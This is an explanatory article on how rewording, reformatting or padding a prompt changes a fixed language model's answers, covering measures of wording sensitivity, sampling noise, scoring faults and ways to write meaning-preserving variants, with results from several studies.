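# Varying the prompt to check or correct unreliable answers from a fixed language model

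## Why the same question gets different answers

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The prompt is the text a user sends to it. People who want the same fact rarely write the same prompt, and a model can answer one prompt correctly and another wrongly even when both have the same meaning. Prompt perturbation uses this weakness by deliberately changing the wording, format or order of a prompt in a way that should leave the right answer unchanged. Each changed version is a variant, and a variant that puts the same question in different words is a paraphrase. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is France's capital?"

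If a question has only one right answer and a model answers two paraphrases of it differently, at least one of the answers is wrong. The method is appealing mainly because users can detect this without knowing the right answer. Agreement is much weaker evidence that an answer is right, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. The method's usefulness therefore depends on why the model gives wrong answers.

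### From prompt to probabilities

A model cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, describe what follows. The lists pass through a stack of layers, where each position takes in information from the tokens before it. By the end, the list at the last position (its hidden state) carries information from the whole prompt. An output layer converts this hidden state into one score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and a formula named softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

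$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, $p_i$ is its probability, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of token is. The program draws one token with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top-scoring token. At temperature zero, the program takes that token, a method called greedy decoding.

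Suppose a model has to answer "true" or "false", and at temperature 1 the probabilities are 55% and 45%. A rewording that lowers the score of "true" by 0.4 relative to "false" reverses them. At temperature zero, the model then answers "true" to the original wording and "false" to the new one. If "true" had started at 99%, the same shift would have lowered it only to 98.5%, and the answer would have stayed the same. Answers flip most easily when the probabilities were already close, which is why a flip has some value as a warning that the answer may be unreliable.

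Why should a rewording move the scores at all? The calculation runs on tokens, and two prompts with the same meaning start from different tokens. Nothing in the design forces their paths through the layers to meet again. Liu and Chu express this as a bound. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the hidden states for two prompts with the same meaning, and $\pi(y \mid h)$ the probability of the next token $y$. Then, to a first approximation,

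$$|\log \pi(y \mid h_1) - \log \pi(y \mid h_0)| \le \|\nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)\| \cdot \|h_1 - h_0\|$$

The first factor on the right measures how steeply the log probability changes as the hidden state moves. The second is the distance between the two prompts' hidden states. In Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, Liu and Chu found that this distance grew from near 0 in the early layers to about 70. If the layers gave prompts with the same meaning similar hidden states, the distance would shrink towards zero and the answer could hardly change.

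The bound only limits how large the change can be, and the approximation holds only for hidden states that lie close together. Liu and Chu's intervention is more convincing. When they forced the distance between hidden states to zero at a chosen layer, sensitivity to the prompt consistently fell. Their largest model had about 4 billion weights (the numbers adjusted during training), so applying this result to much larger commercial models is an extrapolation. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) offer a looser conjecture that models pick up surface patterns in training, and different words then trigger different associations.

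### Noise, wording and persistent error

Sampling noise is the difference between answers to the identical prompt. It persists even at temperature zero, where tokens are no longer drawn at random. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports an experiment in which a large Qwen model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

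Both birthplaces are right, so this difference did no harm, but every later token depends on the earlier ones. The texts differ because computers round when they add, so the order of the additions slightly affects the sum. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch changes the order, so the answer depends on how busy the server is. When Thinking Machines made the order independent of the batch size, all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a separate speed test, the best version of the fix took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics processors can also change the output.

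Wording sensitivity is the difference in answers that comes from the form of the prompt. In one example from *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026), Llama-3.2-3B had to count a repeated token, and the correct answer was 10. The original instruction produced 14, two other phrasings produced 8, and two more produced 10.

Running each wording only once cannot show how much of such a spread is noise. That requires repeating each wording as well as changing it. Faghih and colleagues did this with a Qwen model and found that, on one set of questions, its answers differed in correctness in 6.6% of repeats but 17.2% of rewordings. Answers can depend heavily on wording even when noise is low. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), which had models pick genes from experimental data, two similar prompts could each return a highly stable list, yet for some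 models the two lists had very little in common. Those two prompts differed slightly in emphasis, however, so part of the gap may be meaning drift, an unintended change in what the prompt asks.

Ahn and Yin (2025), in *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, call these two effects "randomness inconsistency" and "paraphrase inconsistency". Neither term covers a persistent error, a wrong answer that the model gives under nearly every variant. For example, a model might answer "Sydney" both when asked for the capital of Australia and when asked which city is the seat of the Australian government. Its consistency, meaning how often it gives the same answer across variants, would be perfect even though both answers are wrong.

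Asking a model the same question repeatedly gives a hint of how often it is consistently wrong. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, asked multiple-choice questions ten times each. At a low temperature, Llama-3.3-70B chose the same option at least nine times on 98% of the questions, and that option was wrong on 18% of all questions. Rewording the questions might correct some of these mistakes, but the experiment did not test this.

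### 719 hypotheses, ten times each

*Unstable Intelligence* (Cicek, Ulu and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily sampling noise and steady error can be mistaken for each other. The researchers took 719 hypotheses from 127 articles in marketing and management journals, asked ChatGPT whether each was true or false, and compared its replies with the articles' findings. They asked each question ten times in identical words, using GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and GPT-5 mini in mid-2025. In Washington State University's *AI gets a D*, Mesut Cicek, who led the study, recalls "several cases where there were five true, five false".

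| Result over ten identical prompts | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Right all ten times | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Mixed | 19.8% | 13.2% |
| Wrong all ten times | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Average accuracy | 76.5% | 80% |
| Accuracy on unsupported hypotheses | 13.6% | 16.4% |

In 2025, ChatGPT gave at least one wrong answer on more than a quarter of the hypotheses tested by Cicek and colleagues. It got 13.9% of the hypotheses wrong every time and gave a mix of right and wrong answers on another 13.2%, about 95 hypotheses. Cicek and colleagues stress the combined figure and present it as inconsistency, but only the mixed answers show sampling noise. The mixed share fell by a third in a year, while the share that was always wrong did not change.

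This matters for the same paper's advice that managers ask a question several times and compare the answers. In 2025, one answer in five was wrong on average, and roughly 70% of those wrong answers were on hypotheses that ChatGPT got wrong all ten times. Repeating the question could have exposed at most the other 30%.

Many of the steady failures seem to come from a strong bias towards "true". When the original research had not supported a hypothesis, ChatGPT judged it correctly only 16.4% of the time (last row of the table). The bias has little effect on the average because most published hypotheses find support. Even if ChatGPT had judged every supported hypothesis correctly, it could have reached 80% accuracy overall only if at least 76% of the 719 hypotheses were supported. A program that always answered "true" would therefore have scored at least 76%, within four points of ChatGPT. The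 paper's adjustment for chance gives 60%, but this overstates the model's performance because it uses a coin toss as the baseline.

A few of the "wrong" answers may be defensible, since a hypothesis that fails in one article may still be true, as Cicek and colleagues acknowledge. And because the wording never changed, we can't tell from the study which of the steady failures are persistent errors and which would have disappeared under a paraphrase.

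### Working with a fixed model

Retraining a model to correct a lean towards "true" is often not an option. A fixed model is one whose weights the user cannot or will not change, so the user can vary only its inputs and how its outputs are handled. Many commercial models are fixed because the provider runs them on its own servers and does not release the weights. A user who has the weights may lack the hardware or labelled examples needed for training. An organisation that has approved one version of a model for sensitive work may also prefer not to retrain it, because it would then have to test the model again.

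Providers can retire a fixed model. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) studied fifteen models, and providers retired two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, between the first data collection and a follow-up check. A procedure that uses only prompts and answers can be applied to a replacement model, but its users have to test it again there.

### Checking an answer or correcting it

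Take a team that has 1,000 factual questions, each with one short right answer, and runs them through a fixed model to fill a database. Suppose that the model gets 800 right and 200 wrong when the team asks each question once. Nobody on the team knows which 200. The team now writes four paraphrases of every question and collects five answers to each, at the price of 5,000 calls to the model where 1,000 would have done. What should it do with the extra answers? (The figures that follow are invented for illustration.)

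The team can use the variants as a check. It leaves the original answer unchanged but flags it as doubtful if the variants disagree, then withholds it, looks it up or passes it to a person. Suppose the team flags 150 of 1,000 answers, and 90 of those are wrong. The 850 unflagged answers still contain 110 errors, a rate of 13%, down from 20% across all 1,000. Someone has to look at the 150 flagged answers, including 60 that were right.

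Varying the prompt can also correct answers, for instance by replacing the original answer with the one that most of the variants produced. Suppose this fixes 40 wrong answers but makes 15 right ones wrong. The number of right answers in the database rises from 800 to 825 without anyone looking anything up. The database also has 175 unmarked errors, 15 of which the procedure introduced.

Errors that persist across wordings limit both checking and correction. If 100 of the 200 wrong answers are the same under all five wordings, comparing the answers won't detect those errors and voting won't correct them, so both methods can help only with the other 100.

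Which use suits the team depends on what happens to an error that slips through. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* distinguishes tasks where someone can easily recognise a failure and try again from tasks where outputs flow unchecked into other systems. If the model answers a question correctly under 80% of all possible wordings, five random wordings will produce at least one right answer with probability $1 - 0.2^5$, or 99.97%. That is excellent if a person or a test program can pick out the right answer. But the probability that all five will be right is $0.8^5$, only 33%. A team with a reviewer can accept answers that vary, and may even want them to. If nobody will look at the database again, a wrong replacement does as much damage as a wrong original, so the team has good reason to leave a doubtful entry blank.

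## Measuring how much answers depend on wording

The team with 1,000 questions does not know whether rewording will help. If most of the 200 errors recur under every wording, the extra calls are wasted money. To find out, the team can test a sample of questions whose answers it already knows, putting each to the model in several wordings and measuring how the answers change. The choice of measure matters, because a model can keep almost the same average accuracy while changing its answers to many individual questions.

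### Six measures on five questions

Suppose a model judges five statements as true (T) or false (F), and sees each in an original prompt and four variants. The answers below are invented.

| Statement | Correct answer | Original | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Variant 3 | Variant 4 | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | T | T | T | T | T | 5 of 5 |
| 2 | T | T | F | T | F | F | 2 of 5 |
| 3 | F | T | F | F | F | T | 3 of 5 |
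| 4 | F | T | T | T | T | T | 0 of 5 |
| 5 | T | T | T | F | T | T | 4 of 5 |

Let $a_{ij}$ be the answer to question $i$ under wording $j$, where $j = 0$ is the original and $j = 1, \dots, k$ are the variants. Let $c_{ij}$ be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $m_i$ be the answer that question $i$ receives most often. There are $N$ questions, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Faghih and colleagues define these measures, some of them under other names:

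| Measure | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original wording | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i c_{i0}$ | 3/5 = 60% |
| Mean accuracy over wordings | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{1}{k+1}\sum_j c_{ij}$ | 14/25 = 56% |
| Mismatch rate | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[a_{i0} \neq m_i]$ | 2/5 = 40% |
| Share of questions with conflicting answers | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[a_{ij} \text{ not all equal}]$ | 3/5 = 60% |
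| Accuracy on at least one wording | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_j c_{ij}$ | 4/5 = 80% |
| Accuracy on all wordings | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \min_j c_{ij}$ | 1/5 = 20% |

The mismatch rate of 40% comes from statements 2 and 3. On statement 2, the original wording gets the right answer and most wordings get the wrong one, while the reverse happens on statement 3. These changes cancel in the average, so the two accuracies at the top, 60% and 56%, make the model look fairly stable when viewed alone. Statement 4 is a persistent error, so it adds nothing to either the mismatch rate or the share of conflicts.

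Those two measures, unlike the accuracies, need no answer key, so a team can compute them on questions that nobody has answered yet. Adding wordings can only raise accuracy on at least one wording and lower accuracy on all wordings, so neither figure means much without the number of wordings used.

### How evenly the answers split

A question whose answers split four to one counts as a conflict just like one that splits three to two. Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, propose a finer measure for classification, where the model picks from a fixed list of $C$ classes. Let $p_x(y)$ be the share of wordings under which the model puts item $x$ in class $y$. The sensitivity of the item is

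$$S(x) = -\frac{1}{\ln C}\sum_y p_x(y)\,\ln p_x(y)$$

Sensitivity is 0 if the model always picks the same class and 1 if it picks all classes equally often. In the example, statements 1 and 4 have a sensitivity of 0, statement 5 has 0.72, and statements 2 and 3 have 0.97. The average is 0.53. Calculating sensitivity doesn't require an answer key either.

Their other measure has the unfortunate name "consistency", although it compares different items and not different wordings of one item. For two items $x$ and $x'$ with the same correct class, it is

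$$C(x, x') = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_y |p_x(y) - p_{x'}(y)|$$

The model labels statement 1 true under all wordings and statement 5 true under 80% of them, so this pair scores 0.8. The pair of statements 1 and 2 scores 0.4, and the pair of statements 2 and 5 scores 0.6. The average for the three true statements is 0.6. Errica and colleagues also pair each item with itself, which raises the average to 0.73 here but makes little difference in a class with hundreds of items.

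The two numbers are most useful together. If sensitivity is high and rewording the prompt changes the answers for items of a class in the same way, the prompt probably describes that class badly. If the answers change in different ways, the problem may be in the model, and a better prompt is less likely to fix it. Neither number measures accuracy, so a model that always picks the same class gets perfect scores on both.

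Errica and colleagues tested Llama-3-70B, Mixtral-8x7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o with 30 rephrasings of the task instruction. One of the tasks was to sort questions by the kind of answer they ask for. The ten questions with the highest sensitivity for Llama-3 all asked for a date, such as when the telephone was invented. The instruction did not say how to classify dates. The researchers added a sentence saying that dates count as numbers, and correct answers to these ten questions rose from 152 to 259 out of 300. Measuring sensitivity thus helped them find an omission in the prompt that voting over rephrasings would not have reliably corrected. However, they report the gain only for the ten questions that prompted the change, which makes the fix look more effective than it would across the whole task.

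### Thirteen models on four benchmarks

The largest set of measurements in this section comes from Faghih and colleagues. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3 8B, Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen-2.5 7B and six sizes of Qwen 3, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights. The questions came from four benchmarks: 1,129 from SimpleQA (short factual questions), 511 from TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions), 989 from GSM8K (school word problems) and 152 from MATH-500 (harder mathematics). GPT-4.1 mini wrote the paraphrases, and automatic filters removed those that seemed to change the meaning. Every model used greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling.

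Four judge models labelled each factual answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and a label counted only if at least three of them agreed. Mathematical answers were marked only as right or wrong, and equivalent forms such as 0.25 and 1/4 counted as the same answer.

Mean accuracy on the paraphrases was usually within 5 points of accuracy on the original wording. The largest gap was on MATH-500, where Qwen-3 1.7B fell from 80.7% to 73.5%. On GSM8K, all 13 models did worse on average on the paraphrases, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. Random changes in which problems each model got right would not lower accuracy for every model. The models may have seen the original problems in training, or some paraphrases may have lost a detail, since human checkers disagreed with the filters on about 8% of GSM8K pairs.

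The answers to individual questions moved far more. For six of the models, the table gives the mismatch rate and then the share of questions with conflicting labels, in per cent. (The conflict figures seem to leave out the original wording, which is how one of them can be smaller than the mismatch rate.)

| Model | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14 / 30 | 9 / 21 | 3 / 15 | 5 / 8 |
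| GPT-4o | 19 / 34 | 16 / 28 | 3 / 16 | 10 / 12 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 3 / 4 | 19 / 30 | 11 / 28 | 22 / 32 |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 9 / 8 | 22 / 41 | 18 / 48 | 23 / 27 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 22 / 47 | 23 / 39 | 11 / 32 | 12 / 21 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 15 / 35 | 14 / 26 | 4 / 16 | 6 / 12 |

The highest mismatch rate was 23.3%, for Qwen-3 0.6B on MATH-500. That rate comes from only 129 questions, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 16% to 31%. The highest share of conflicts was 47.6%, for the same model on GSM8K.

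Qwen-3 1.7B on TruthfulQA is the clearest real example of answer changes that cancel out in overall accuracy. Its accuracy was 16.9% both on the original wordings and by majority over the paraphrases. But Faghih and colleagues' flip rates imply that about 5.7% of the questions went from right to not right, and another 5.7% went the opposite way.

A mismatch can occur without a right answer under either wording. On SimpleQA, Qwen-3 1.7B had a 22% mismatch rate but answered only 1.1% of the original questions correctly. Nearly all of its mismatches were switches between a wrong answer and no answer. GPT-4.1 had a 14% mismatch rate on SimpleQA, and about 9 of those 14 percentage points involved a right answer. A switch between answering and declining is still a useful warning, but voting among the model's answers can't produce the right one if none of them is correct.

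Labeling answers only as correct or wrong also misses some disagreement, because two different wrong numbers get the same label. On MATH-500, GPT-3.5's answers to two random paraphrases of a question had different labels 13% of the time and were different numbers 35% of the time. A team without an answer key sees only the numbers, so it would notice more disagreement than the label-based figures suggest.

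### Model size and step-by-step reasoning

Qwen 3 comes in several sizes and can answer with or without first writing out a long chain of reasoning, which allows a fairly clean comparison of the effects of size and reasoning. On GSM8K without reasoning, the mismatch rate fell from 17.7% for the smallest model to 4.1% for the largest. Reasoning lowered the rate at every size, to 12.5% for the smallest model and 3.1% for the largest. The pattern on MATH-500 and TruthfulQA was similar.

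On SimpleQA, reasoning raised the mismatch rate for four of the six sizes. For Qwen-3 0.6B, the rate rose from 9.1% to 28.4%, higher than any in the table above. Without reasoning, this model declined to answer 90% of the original questions, so its responses were consistent but rarely useful. With reasoning, it declined only 38% and got almost all the rest wrong. Reasoning can help a model do arithmetic, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as a prizewinner's name. The comparison is slightly inexact because the reasoning figures cover 865 questions and the others cover 1,106.

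Size is a poorer guide to stability across model families. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications* (Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on office tasks such as summarising support chats. Ministral 3 with 8 billion weights was more stable than GPT OSS with 120 billion under small edits to spelling, punctuation, tone and phrasing. Llama-3.1, also with 8 billion weights, was the least stable of the 11.

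### Is one right answer a sign of knowledge?

On TruthfulQA, GPT-4o answered 56.6% of the original questions correctly. It answered 72.2% correctly under at least one paraphrase, and 40.2% correctly under every wording. For Qwen-3 4B, the figures were 35.7%, 63.0% and 16.9%. Faghih and colleagues interpret accuracy on at least one wording as latent knowledge, which the model has but often fails to retrieve. They argue that a model would rarely answer correctly by luck, because these are open questions with thousands of possible answers.

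That is true of a model that guesses blindly among all the cities in the world. A model that has narrowed the field to four candidates, and picks one at random each time, is right 25% of the time. Over ten independent tries, the chance that it is right at least once is

$$1 - 0.75^{10} \approx 0.94$$

So this guesser would score 94% on the measure of latent knowledge. Answers to paraphrases are not independent, which weakens the effect, but smaller chances of a correct answer also add up over several paraphrases. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 answered 20.4% of the questions it had missed in the original wording correctly under at least one paraphrase. With eight paraphrases, a 3% chance of a correct answer on each would be enough to produce that rate. GPT-4.1 may well know some of these answers, but the rate alone isn't evidence that it does.

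The share of wordings that produce the right answer would be more informative than whether any of them does. A model that answers correctly under seven wordings out of ten probably has the fact, whereas one right answer among nine different wrong ones looks like luck. A team can also ask the original prompt as many times as it has paraphrases, with random sampling turned on. If the repeats produce at least one right answer just as often, the rewording itself has not helped. Faghih and colleagues treat repeated sampling separately and do not make this comparison. Accuracy on at least one wording is only an upper limit for methods that choose among the collected answers.

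### Separating wording from noise

Greedy decoding does not remove all noise, so the mismatch rates above may overstate the effect of wording. In the earlier test of a Qwen model, repeating the same prompt changed an answer between right and wrong more than a third as often as rewording it did.

A little algebra shows what to subtract. Suppose a model gives answer A with probability $p$ under the original wording and $q$ under a paraphrase, and otherwise gives answer B. Two runs of the original differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, and two runs of the paraphrase with probability $2q(1-q)$. One run of each differs with probability $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$. Subtracting the average of the two noise rates leaves

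$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) - \big[p(1-p) + q(1-q)\big] = (p-q)^2$$

which is zero exactly when the wording makes no difference. With $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.5$, the two wordings disagree 50% of the time. Repeats disagree 18% of the time for the original and 50% for the paraphrase, an average of 34%, so wording accounts for 16 points. A team that repeated only the original would subtract 18 and credit wording with 32 points, twice the true figure. It should repeat the paraphrases as well.

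Bogavelli and colleagues built such a baseline by calling each model twice with the same prompt. Their score is the percentage of output pairs that did not differ in both content and quality. GPT-4.1 judged the pairs for most tasks.

| Model | Identical prompt | Small edits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 93.3 | 90.7 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 98.3 | 92.5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 92.8 | 76.2 |
| Average of 11 models | 94.3 | 85.5 |

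For GPT 5.2, 9.3% of the pairs changed after an edit, but 6.7% changed with no edit, so most of its apparent sensitivity to small edits could be noise. Noise explains less than a third of Llama-3.1 8B's apparent sensitivity. GPT 5.2 and Ministral 3, both from December 2025, are the newest models in these measurements, so a team with a later model should run the comparison itself.

The amount of rewording also affects how often answers change. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1 8B judge from each of 100 patient descriptions whether the patient could manage at home. The model reversed its judgement in 6% of cases when a paraphrase changed 5% of the tokens, and in 14% when it changed 60%. Mismatch rates are therefore comparable only if the variants change about the same proportion of the text.

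They mainly criticized research that changes one detail of a prompt and attributes every changed answer to that detail. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of 919 medical exam questions when the researchers swapped the patient's gender, and to 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence. In a separate experiment with two Llama models, changes to gender or style had effects larger than sampling noise in 14 of 24 comparisons. In 12 of those 14, the effect was no larger than a paraphrase of similar length could explain, which repeating the identical prompt would not have revealed.

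To test whether a difference between two such rates is more than chance, Yang and colleagues draw 1,000 new samples from the questions, with replacement, each the same size as the original set, and compute both rates on each sample. If the supposedly larger rate is equal or smaller in more than about 5% of the samples, the evidence for a difference is weak. The same test can compare rewordings with repeats.

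### When the scoring is at fault

A change in the score can also come from the scoring program. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) report a drastic case in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, on a set of multiple-choice science questions called ARC-Challenge. One of their five prompt variants asked the models to think step by step and put the letter of the answer on the last line, but the scoring program looked for the letter at the start. It marked most of the answers wrong because they began with words like "Let" or "The".

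Average accuracy over five models (Llama-3.2-3B, Phi-4-mini, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B) fell from 79.6% to 14.2%, but nearly all of the drop was due to a scoring fault. Accuracy returned to 75.5% when the researchers searched the same outputs for phrases such as "Final answer". It reached 80.8% when they instead appended "Final answer:" to each output and made the model add a single letter.

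All five models scored below the 25% that blind guessing would give, which was a warning sign. A score below chance also casts doubt on another result of the audit. Karmakar and Chatterjee tested ten models of 1 to 8 billion weights and found no reliable link between a model's size and the gap between its best and worst wordings. But one of them, a 7-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1, had a gap of 91.6 points on a task with only two possible answers. Its worst wording must have scored below 9%, when random guessing would get about 50%. The program probably failed to recognise the model's answers there as well. Anyone who measures wording sensitivity should keep the full outputs and read some of those marked wrong.

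In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the sensitivity reported in the literature to such faults. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Ministral-8B, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates each and greedy decoding. Where possible, they scored the answers both by the usual rigid rules and by having Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether each answer matched the correct one in meaning. The rigid rule for one benchmark counts shared words, so "Fifty years" earns only half credit when the reference answer is "50 years".

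On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy under the rigid rule ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became more consistent across templates, with the average correlation between rankings rising from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order every time. On mathematics problems, a rule-based program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's. Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity may be more a product of the evaluation than a flaw in the models.

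Hua and colleagues make a strong case about swings in average accuracy. It weakens the findings of Faghih and colleagues much less, because they also reported small movements in the average and their judges accepted differently phrased answers, though inconsistent judging could still add some false mismatches. Checking a single answer depends on whether that answer changes, and here the data of Hua and colleagues point against their own conclusion. They had people grade the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates, and only 73% of the questions received the same grade throughout. For Gemma-2 on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 52%, and the graders there agreed with each other almost perfectly.

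Both studies tested GPT-4.1 mini. On SimpleQA, its grade changed across templates for 12% of the questions in the sceptics' human-graded sample, while Faghih and colleagues found conflicting labels for 18%. On mathematics, the figures were 32% and 7.5%, respectively. The sceptics' mathematics templates also changed the worked examples in the prompt, which may explain why their figure was higher.

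## Writing prompt variants that keep the meaning

All these measurements assume that every variant means the same thing as the original prompt. If a rewording changes the question, a model can answer both versions correctly and still look inconsistent. The examples below start from one prompt: "A bakery sells 30 loaves a day and closes on Sundays. How many loaves does it sell in four weeks? Answer with a number only." The right answer is 30 × 6 × 4 = 720.

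### Six kinds of change

| Kind | Example | What a changed answer can reveal | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of the question | "A bakery that shuts on Sundays sells 30 loaves on each day it opens. What are its sales over four weeks?" | The answer hangs on particular words | Meaning drift |
| Rewording of the instruction | "Reply with just the figure." | The answer hangs on how the prompt describes the task | One bad wording spoils every question |
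| Layout or output format | The label "Question:" before the text, and a request for the answer in a table | The answer hangs on form alone | The scoring program misreads the new format |
| Tone or role | "You are a careful accountant. Could you please work out…" | The answer hangs on the user's style | The role changes what counts as a good answer |
| Translation and back | "The bakery sells 30 loaves every day and rests on Sunday. How many can it sell in four weeks?" | Much the same as a paraphrase | Lost terms, tenses and plurals |
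| Added irrelevant text | A paragraph about the weather before the question | The answer hangs on the surroundings | The text turns out to be relevant |

Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question is a layout change too, but it needs methods of its own.

Reworded instructions take less work to check than reworded questions. If the team with 1,000 questions paraphrases each one four times, it has 4,000 texts to check, whereas four wordings of "Answer with a number only" serve all the questions and can be read in a minute. But rewording can make an instruction more or less specific. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts "Check the inputs" with "Validate function parameters". A programmer might use either for the same job, but "Check the inputs" is vaguer and could also mean checking whether the values make sense.

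Xie and colleagues had a model answer 12,000 instructions, each in its original form and ten variants, and had another model score the answers out of 100. Instructions with high and steady scores contained more technical terms and more explicit directives, such as "compare and contrast". Technical terms specify what a question is about, so a writer of variants should usually keep them. The researchers call the link between high averages and low spread a scaling law, but part of it is arithmetic. If eleven answers all score 95, changing one score to 20 lowers the average to 88 and raises the standard deviation from 0 to 22.

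Trivial formatting changes moved accuracy by up to 76 points in work by Sclar and others, which Faghih and colleagues cite. Before a team varies the output format, it should confirm that its scoring program reads every format correctly.

Translating a prompt into another language and back produces a paraphrase without anyone having to specify how it should differ. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, translated 164 programming problems into Chinese and back. Given ten attempts per problem, GPT-4o mini solved 5.7% more of them at least once than it did with the original wording. Direct rephrasing gained up to 8.5%. Translation also gives the writer less control. Chinese nouns usually have the same form in the singular and the plural, so a question about the author of a report can come back as one about its authors.

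### One extra word

Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt PerturbAItions*, tested tone by adding one word to the end of 900 questions from three benchmarks. The word was a polite one such as "please", a random one such as "banana", or an insult of one of three strengths. Seven models had to answer in a single token at temperature zero. In a second run, they could answer freely. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the two commercial models.

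| Model and form of answer | No added word | Polite | Random | Strong insult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, one token | 64.7 | 63.3 | 60.3 | 62.0 |
| GPT-5-nano, free | 76.2 | 75.8 | 74.6 | 75.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, one token | 59.1 | 59.9 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, free | 79.4 | 80.4 | 77.7 | 77.5 |

The paper's main finding is that a stray word lowers accuracy in most models, but this depends heavily on the one-token limit. With the limit, 24 of the 35 comparisons with the unchanged prompt were statistically significant, but only four were without it. This may be largely because a model that starts by reacting to "banana" has used up its only token. When the model can write a full answer, tone will probably have little effect on average accuracy. Individual answers may still change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and the study does not count those changes.

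Roles also seem to be weak variants. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini 100 attempts at each of 399 simple programming tasks. With the plain prompt, it solved 82.1% of them at least once. Role descriptions such as "You are a perfectionist" raised this to 82.6%, and lines from the nonsense poem "Jabberwocky" lowered it to 81.6%. Instructions to write the program in different styles, for instance with the tests first, raised it to 89.9%. Those instructions change the request, but this is harmless here because any program that passes the task's tests counts as right.

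### Irrelevant text in front of the question

Added text has an advantage over every kind of rewording: the question itself stays the same word for word. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. Each model answered every question 20 times without the nonsense and 20 times with it, twice for each of ten different texts. Let $\Delta_i$ be the change in the share of right answers to question $i$. The average of $\Delta_i$ shows the effect on accuracy, while instability is the average size of the change in either direction:

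$$I = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|$$

Sampling noise alone makes $I$ positive. To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues drew artificial "with" and "without" groups from the plain runs only, computed $I$ for these groups and subtracted the result. They corrected the average loss on the worst-affected tenth of questions in the same way. The results below are for MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. Reasoning was mostly switched off, though Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite used its lowest reasoning setting.

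| Model | Accuracy without added text (%) | Average change (points) | Instability (points) | Loss on worst tenth (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

As with paraphrases, gains and losses on individual questions largely cancel out on average. Even ten nonsense tokens had some effect. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step cut its instability from 4.3 to 1.3 points.

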